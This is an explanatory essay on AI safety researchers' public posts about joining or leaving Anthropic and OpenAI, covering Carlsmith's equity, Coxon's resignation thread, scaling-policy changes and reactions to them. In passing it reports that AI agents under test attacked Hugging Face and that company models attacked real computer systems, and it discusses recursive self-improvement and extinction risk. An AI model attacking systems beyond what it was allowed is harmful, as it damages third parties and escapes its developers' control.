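Carlsmith didn't think he needed to show that Anthropic is net positive. He argued that a particular person's work there can do good even if the company is net negative. Someone who joins a harmful institution makes it better at doing harm by default, but the good their own work does can outweigh that harm. He knew people doing safety work at AI companies, including Hubinger, and it seemed to him both useful and morally right that they were there.

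The argument is sound, since a doctor can do good in a badly run prison. But treating prisoners does little to strengthen the prison, whereas a Claude with better judgement is also a better product, so Carlsmith's work would help Anthropic compete. The argument better suits a researcher who looks for flaws in the company's safety claims.

Carlsmith also leaves part of his argument unexplained. To justify joining, his work at Anthropic has to do more good than he could have done elsewhere, as well as outweigh any harm from strengthening the company. He wrote that much of his uncertainty was about the comparison with other work, and that he was "not going to explain the details" of his thinking. In a footnote, he added that the chance to do better work elsewhere was the most likely reason he would leave. He may have had good reasons to be discreet, as the details could have involved other employers,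 but readers couldn't check the consideration he thought most likely to change his mind.

One critic on the EA Forum suggested that Carlsmith could instead have worked for an international treaty on AI, as a lobbyist, diplomat or public communicator. Another user, calebp, was more sympathetic, writing in a comment on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that many people who could join Anthropic could do something more ambitious, but that career decisions depend on things observers can't see, such as how well someone fits a team.

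### Restraint, talent and speech

Carlsmith conceded more in his other replies. Some people think safety advocates should concentrate on slowing or stopping frontier AI, and that this is easier from outside the companies, because the companies will resist. Carlsmith agreed that restraint is extremely important. But he argued that a pause only provides time, which somebody has to use to learn how to make AI safe. He also thought companies can help bring about restraint, for example by sharing credible evidence of danger.

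Carlsmith said he was "mostly just biting the bullet" on the complaint that Anthropic already employs too many of the field's safety researchers. He thought this job was better for him at Anthropic than anywhere else, and he saw some benefit in having like-minded colleagues. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky had suggested as a rough rule that eight or nine out of ten talented people who care about safety should go to the most responsible company they can find, and the rest to less responsible ones. If everyone follows that rule and agrees on which company is most responsible, most of them will end up at the same company.

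Carlsmith took more care to protect his freedom to speak. Before joining, he agreed to get Anthropic's approval for public writing about his work there. He could write freely about everything else, including AI, if he made clear that he spoke only for himself, and he would informally keep the communications staff up to date on his plans. He can therefore call the whole industry reckless without approval, but the company can veto what he writes about the subject he will know best, Claude's constitution.

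Carlsmith accepted that working at Anthropic might change his views. He had already published many of them, so readers could compare them with what he said later, and he planned to stay in touch with people who disagreed with the company. He didn't rule out moving closer to his colleagues' opinions, since he might learn something that justified it. As for money, he would try to arrange his life so that he would be comfortable leaving or seeing Anthropic's shares lose value.

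The last objection Carlsmith addressed was that by joining he would make Anthropic look safer than it is. He said that the post was partly an attempt to prevent this. He put a "double-digit" probability on the technology "destroying the entire future of the human species", and thought Anthropic had a serious chance of causing this or playing an important role in it. He wrote that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and that a wiser world wouldn't allow any of them to try. Still, he felt better about Anthropic than about some of its competitors.

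Carlsmith showed *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* to communications staff at both organisations before publishing it. He didn't say whether they asked for changes, but they evidently didn't persuade him to remove the starkest claims. Greg Colbourn commented that the post read as "a full justification for not working at Anthropic". Another reader answered that Carlsmith found his own replies stronger than Colbourn did.

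### Equity, pay and an unsigned statement

Readers asked about things the post left out. On LessWrong, one asked why Carlsmith felt comfortable taking equity, arguing that someone in his position shouldn't stand to lose a fortune if he concluded that further training was unsafe.

An Anthropic employee answered first, in a comment on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. The employee had pledged half their equity to charity and didn't notice money affecting their decisions. They thought friends and colleagues distort a person's judgement far more than shares do. Another reader replied that people often don't notice what influences them. The employee agreed that outsiders were entitled to be sceptical.

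Carlsmith was more open about money in his reply than in the post. He agreed that the conflict was real and would be worst in a decision like dropping out of the race, where choosing safety could cost shareholders a great deal. But he said the sum was too large to turn down casually, and that he was weighing both altruistic and personal reasons. He could give some of the money away, and he also wanted security, freedom in his later career, money to help his family, and perhaps the means to raise children. He would accept the equity for now, keep thinking about it, and give it up later if his role or the situation changed.

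He was assuming he would stay long enough for the shares to vest, which not everyone does. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in 2026, two months too early for his to vest, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

Commenters disagreed about whether refusing shares would help. Some thought that Carlsmith in particular should be visibly free of financial conflicts, because people might one day need to rely on his judgement. Another pointed out that an employee who argues for a costly safety measure is more persuasive to colleagues if they hold shares and would lose money too. That may be true, but it doesn't help outsiders, who can't see those arguments.

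Another reader asked Carlsmith how much his pay had changed, even if only as a ratio. Carlsmith doesn't appear to have answered. A commenter estimated that Anthropic was offering mid-level engineers and researchers around $550,000 a year, but nobody knew whether Carlsmith's job was on the same scale.

Carlsmith also explained why he had not signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Employees of several AI companies, including Anthropic, had signed it, and he had just written that no company should be allowed to impose this kind of risk. He said he was unsure about the condition on public support and wanted to think it through, but that he supported the right kind of global ban and might still sign.

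Readers learned from these exchanges that he would hold Anthropic shares, that his own interests had counted in the decision, and why his name was missing from the statement. The exchanges didn't change his decision to join or his plan to take the equity. But he said the question had made him think harder about it, and he publicly committed to reconsidering.

Michael Dickens asked the question that got the most votes on the EA Forum. Carlsmith had written that Anthropic might one day need to drop out of the race on its own, and Dickens asked what conditions would make that a good idea. No answer from Carlsmith appears beneath the question.

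### Anthropic's record

Both men's reasons for joining depend on Anthropic behaving better than its rivals when it matters, but critics say its record makes this unlikely. One EA Forum essay repeats the old complaint that Anthropic pushes the frontier of AI capabilities, and argues that the company also quietly weakened its responsible scaling policy and lobbied to water down safety bills in California and New York. A commenter said this record counted against the reasons Karnofsky and Carlsmith had given. Another essay blames Anthropic's founders for speeding up the field by scaling up the early GPT models at OpenAI.

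*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* responds to several of these points in a footnote. Carlsmith thought that a broken promise about the frontier would be a reason to trust Anthropic's other commitments less. But the company had held back for a time at real cost, so he thought its reluctance had been genuine, and that giving up a genuine intention isn't the same as breaking a promise. He called its past use of secret non-disparagement agreements bad, and agreed that its researchers had helped to accelerate capabilities. He hadn't looked closely at the changes to the scaling policy, but he thought they showed the limits of relying on voluntary rules.

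Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that he mostly wanted to abstain on questions about lobbying because he wasn't on the policy team. But he said that demanding a strict measure doesn't always make it more likely, and that Anthropic would have lost credibility if it had called for a licensing system for AI.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) released the third version of its scaling policy. Karnofsky had led its development, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Anthropic's main argument, as GovAI summarised it, was that risk depends on what every frontier developer does, and that if Anthropic alone slowed down, less careful companies would take the lead. The old policy had also given Anthropic a reason not to admit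 that its models had reached a dangerous level, since admitting it would trigger expensive precautions or even a pause.

Karnofsky defended the change in a forum post that day. He wrote that the policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones, though he accepted that people could easily have thought it was binding. One LessWrong commenter replied that in almost every conversation they'd had with Anthropic employees about this, the employees had called the policy an explicit commitment and told them to hold the company to it.

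In a July 2025 interview, Karnofsky said that people who trusted a company because of an "ironclad commitment" were setting themselves up for disappointment, and that companies were unwise to make such promises. The interview came late and he had a huge conflict of interest, but it predicted what he would do. Readers who knew only his 2024 post about Carnegie, which discussed precommitments, would have expected something quite different from him.

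### What Carlsmith has done since

Carlsmith helped to write the new constitution that Anthropic announced in January 2026. He has kept speaking in public, and in March he gave a talk at Yale Law School, which he published the next month as *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* (Carlsmith, 2026). In the note at the top, he includes the disclaimer he had agreed to use, that he speaks only for himself. He doesn't mention there whether Anthropic approved the talk, although its subject was close to the work for which he needs the company's approval. He was still at Anthropic in October, when Sibarium (2026), in *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’*, counted him among its senior employees.

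Carlsmith had named one fairly specific condition for leaving. If he couldn't do roughly the amount and type of public writing he wanted, he would treat that as a strong reason to go. His public work since then gives no sign that this has happened, though only he knows what he has decided not to write. He also said he would leave if he came to think the job was a mistake, but outsiders can't check that unless he tells them. None of his conditions concerns changes to Anthropic's safety rules, so the company could rewrite its scaling policy three months after he arrived without meeting any of them.

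## Resignations addressed to the public in 2026

Brundage and Carlsmith wrote mostly for people who already followed AI safety, but the best-known resignation post of 2026 reached a much wider audience. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, posted seven messages on X saying that he had resigned from Anthropic that day and that AI companies were putting everyone's life at risk.

Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing and code. Later training teaches it to behave as an assistant. Fortune (2026) describes the large pretraining runs as the source of Claude's core knowledge and capabilities, so Coxon was doing capabilities work. He knew first-hand how fast models were improving but was less of an authority on whether anyone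 would learn to control them.

### The seven posts

Coxon's main charge was that neither company was acting responsibly. He wrote that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" in the thread, which *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduced in full. Self-improving AI systems do the research needed to build better AI systems, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Coxon expected such systems to be able to hack anything and to gain real power and resources.

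He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". He said that executives and senior researchers chose sensible-sounding words when speaking to the press, but that he heard the same people express fear in private.

Coxon thought many OpenAI staff kept building AI because they hadn't "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Anthropic's staff had, in his view, but they believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. Karnofsky had given much the same argument a year earlier as a reason to work at Anthropic. Coxon accepted that his colleagues were sincere but rejected their conclusion. He called trying to get there first a "hubristic gamble" that no private company should launch from its Slack, and said that trying to solve alignment at top speed required extraordinary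 confidence that there was no better course. Karnofsky could reply that dropping out is also a gamble, and Coxon didn't explain why only the people who carry on should need extraordinary confidence.

Coxon was hopeful that American AI companies could agree to slow down. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and he thought "warning shots" like this had made such an agreement more realistic. He was less hopeful about preventing a global race, and said that doing so might require sacrifices such as a temporary ban on improving AI capabilities.

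He ended by asking researchers at AI companies whether they wanted to start training a superintelligence without a rigorous understanding of its mind. He said they could keep working without objecting because "it's happening anyway", or use the moment to call for different conditions, but he didn't tell them to quit.

### How far the thread spread

The Associated Press story *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (MPR News, 2026) said the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Axios reported 115 million views on 9 September, and the blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, gave 169 million on 13 September. One person can account for several views, so these view counts don't show how many people saw the posts. Earlier resignations drew far fewer views. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, put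 Leike's 2024 thread at 6.1 million views, and the February 2026 resignation of Mrinank Sharma, from Anthropic's safeguards team, at about 1 million in two days.

Leike was far more senior than Coxon and had made a similar complaint, so the message alone can't explain the difference. In paddo's view, the thread spread because people still working at the companies confirmed it. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, put more weight on timing. He argued that people had tried for years to raise alarm about AI risk with little effect, but that the Hugging Face attack and AI's recent mathematical breakthroughs had made the public more receptive. Both explanations are plausible, and the view counts aren't enough to tell which factor mattered more.

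Coxon had also planned some publicity. According to paddo, The Wall Street Journal ran an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the thread appeared. Some critics took this as a sign of an organised campaign. Lambert suspected Coxon had asked safety groups to share the thread, but called this normal practice and thought nobody involved had expected such a large audience.

### What Coxon left out

The thread does well on the first two of the six questions, because Coxon's reasons are clear and he judges OpenAI and Anthropic separately. But he gives no example of either company skipping a safety step, and he doesn't mention pay, equity or legal limits on what he could say.

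Some of this came out in his interview with Axios the next day. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, and its staff must stay six months before any shares vest. He said he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still held equity in OpenAI.

Giving up the Anthropic shares is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, because it cost him real money. Carlsmith had decided against that sacrifice when he accepted equity. The OpenAI shares are a conflict of interest, but they mostly give him a financial reason to oppose his own message, because an industry-wide slowdown could lower their value.

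His short time at Anthropic is a bigger problem for the thread, because he described the company's culture with confidence but told readers only that he had spent three years at the two companies combined. Critics thought his time at Anthropic was even shorter than he said. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, cited a report that it was about six weeks but allowed that it might have been a few months.

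Coxon's most important addition was telling Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." This is compatible with the thread, because he thought racing to build superintelligence was irresponsible however carefully a company followed its own procedures. But many readers of "neither company is acting responsibly" will have assumed he had seen something go wrong.

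Coxon didn't name any draft readers. He didn't discuss alternatives such as moving to a safety team or arguing for change from inside, although Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported that he was leaving the industry altogether. He also didn't say what would bring him back, though an agreement to slow down or a rigorous understanding of how AI models think would seem to answer his objections.

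### Hubinger agrees and stays

Evan Hubinger, by then Anthropic's alignment science lead, replied publicly within a day. He wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and that people at the company "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10 per cent within the next decade. Stanciuc reported that Hubinger also said Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

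Hubinger joined in 2023 to be closer to the models he wanted to study, though he was already worried and "quite uncertain" about the company's strategy. His estimate of a "more than" 10 per cent chance of extinction in the next ten years was new. A 10 per cent chance of failure would count against the high-variance bets he defended in 2023, which suit only people who think failure is more likely than not. But his estimate of the total risk, including other failures and later years, could be much higher, so readers still can't tell whether his own numbers support those bets.

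His joining post did not say what would make him leave. His reply also partly fills that gap, since it shows that a substantial chance of extinction and the lack of a plan were not enough. His position isn't necessarily inconsistent, because alignment researchers may have more reason to stay if the danger is that great and the company will carry on regardless.

Another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior staff tended to be more concerned. Marks also gave a less flattering account than Coxon of why companies continue, listing commercial incentives as well as the fear of less responsible rivals. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, noted that Anthropic had largely avoided such public rebukes until then.

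These replies are strong evidence for Coxon's claim about what people inside the companies believe, but much weaker evidence that the belief is true. Lambert thought Coxon was acting in good faith, but argued that the environment at frontier companies, especially Anthropic, distorts their staff's forecasts. He considered complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, and wanted more attention on dangers such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. He also doubted that self-improvement would speed up progress as much as insiders expect, because people and organisations would remain bottlenecks.

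Researchers outside Anthropic have given similar estimates to Hubinger's, though. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the typical respondent gave a 5 per cent chance of extinction or something similarly bad, and 10 per cent when asked specifically about losing control of AI.

### Amodei and other critics

Dario Amodei first responded in detail on 12 September, in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." paddo compared the essay with the thread and found that the two men agreed about the danger but not the remedy. Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving capabilities, whereas Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". They also disagreed about who should decide, since Coxon didn't think a private company should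 be making this choice and Amodei was proposing a pace for his own company.

Some critics thought Coxon had frightened people without helping them. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, objected that he had not said what anyone should do about the danger. This is a little unfair, as Coxon had mentioned agreements between companies and a possible ban. But his only direct request was to AI researchers, who made up a tiny fraction of his readers.

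He was more specific at Stanford on 9 November. Grayson (2026) reported in *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown* that he wanted governments to limit training to 5 per cent of AI computing power, with an international agency monitoring chips to enforce the limit. He also criticised the companies more harshly, saying that they "only give lip service to slowing down" to prevent a mass exodus of staff.

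### What followed the thread, and what it caused

According to Lichtenberg, politicians responded within about 48 hours: the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed banning "out-of-control" model development. Senator Bernie Sanders was already working on a bill to pause AI development when Coxon resigned.

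In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies had already signed a letter asking for tools to slow down automated AI development, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some training after their models attacked real computer systems. Anthropic had recently promised to put safety before speed when the two conflict, according to MPR News. Amodei's essay came four days after the thread, which may have affected its timing or tone, but Anthropic was already moving in that direction.

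The thread most clearly affected what other people said. Hubinger and Marks replied to it directly, and one former colleague brought forward his own essay because of it. There is no comparable evidence that it changed a law or a company's plans. On 9 November, Coxon told his Stanford audience, "I very much feel like I'm still shouting into the wind." *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares began trading ten days later and that the company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of the day. Outside its headquarters that day, Coxon spoke to more than 100 protesters who wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement.

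### Three other leaving posts

Joe Benton, the colleague who brought his essay forward, had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before he published *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) on 11 September, so news reports that counted him among the current staff backing Coxon were wrong. He wrote to build support among the general public for outside scrutiny. He argued that political will to slow down was unlikely while nobody outside the companies could see what was happening inside them. He asked people to demand more disclosure, stricter reporting of accidents and near misses, and independent checks of whether companies meet minimum safety standards. He was about to join METR, a nonprofit that does such checks, so he was also arguing for his new employer's work, and he was open about that. He didn't say whether he still owned Anthropic shares,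 which readers would want to know about someone who will assess AI companies.

David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, explained his departure in an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October, addressed to readers with no special knowledge of AI. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he thought that OpenAI rushed from launch to launch with too little time for care, and that new rules alone wouldn't fix this. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants and busy airports, which have layers of backup so that one person's mistake doesn't cause a disaster. Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, reported his blunter verdict that the "culture is broken". OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. It had just cancelled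 a model after finding safety problems in testing, which suggests that its checks sometimes work. But Robinson's complaint is discouraging for anyone who followed Brundage's 2024 advice to join OpenAI and improve its culture, especially as Leike had made a similar complaint five months before that advice.

Shaya Zarkesh, who joined Anthropic in October 2024 and came to lead a research infrastructure team, published *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) on 26 November, about three months after quitting. He believed that Anthropic's founders and staff were sincere, and that their sincerity was part of the problem. He argued that people who are sure their company is the most responsible have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and so to compromise on safety when caution would mean losing the lead. They also have a reason to keep thinking badly of their rivals, because the more trustworthy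 OpenAI seems, the harder it is to justify racing against it. He wanted his former colleagues to question these beliefs so that the companies could trust each other enough to agree on a slower pace. In September, paddo had written that Amodei's agreement with Coxon "changed nothing", but Zarkesh, who updated his letter on 1 December, credited Anthropic with letting in outside evaluators, delaying its next big pretraining run and moving many capabilities researchers to safety work.

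### Posts written on the day of a move

Zarkesh had doubts about Anthropic before he left, but he wrote that he "didn't fully appreciate the extent of my own motivated reasoning until I left". Motivated reasoning means arguing towards a conclusion one wants to be true. If he is right, a post written on someone's last day still reflects some of the employer's assumptions, even when it criticises the employer. Joining posts have a related problem. Carlsmith explained his decision two weeks before he started, when he had reason to want it to be right and hadn't yet seen the company from inside.

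Time away from an organisation can also bias a former employee's judgement. Zarkesh spent those three months talking with staff at other companies, people in AI safety and journalists. Someone who has given up a good job also has a motive to believe that leaving was right. Coxon became more critical between September and November, but it is hard to know whether his judgement had improved or he had spent more time with people who shared his views.

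The big advantage of a post written on the day is that hindsight can't alter it. Researchers would help readers most by publishing one post on the day and another some months later, so that readers could see what had changed. Ngo came close to this by accident with his later comment about OpenAI's leaders.

### A call to leave, and reasons to stay

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, made a more direct appeal than Coxon's. In *Bengio* (2026), an open letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work, he urged people who truly prioritise safety to leave frontier AI companies. He admitted that his own motivated reasoning had led him to play down the risks for years so that he could continue the work he loved. He argued that safety teams were not slowing the race enough and that their work sometimes conflicted with the companies' aim of making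 the next model easier to ship.

Bengio conceded that there are "real reasons" to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. He also had an interest in the outcome, as he was recruiting for LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build safe AI, which had just received more than $200 million from the Canadian and German governments. His letter is therefore partly a job advertisement, but it also answers the objection that safety researchers have nowhere else to go. Karnofsky's objection that such an exodus would barely slow progress is harder to answer.

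Full-length posts about staying are rare. Hubinger and Marks each published a few sentences in reply to Coxon, and Marks was explaining why companies continue rather than defending his own choice. This may be partly because staying has no date, so nobody expects an announcement. An employee who writes one also risks sounding like a spokesperson, or alarming colleagues by listing what would make them leave. The public therefore hears mostly from people who have just decided to move, and rarely from the much larger number who considered leaving and stayed.

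Capabilities researchers often explain even less. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and one of the best-known researchers in the field, briefly announced in May 2026 that he was joining Anthropic. According to Fortune, Anthropic said he would start a team that uses Claude to speed up pretraining research. In March, he had let an AI agent work unattended on a small language model for two days. It ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which he said cut the training time of a larger model by 11 per cent. This is an early form of the self-improvement over which Coxon, who worked on pretraining at Anthropic, resigned four months later. Karpathy's move probably mattered more to the pace of AI than Carlsmith's did, but he shared far less of his reasoning with the public.
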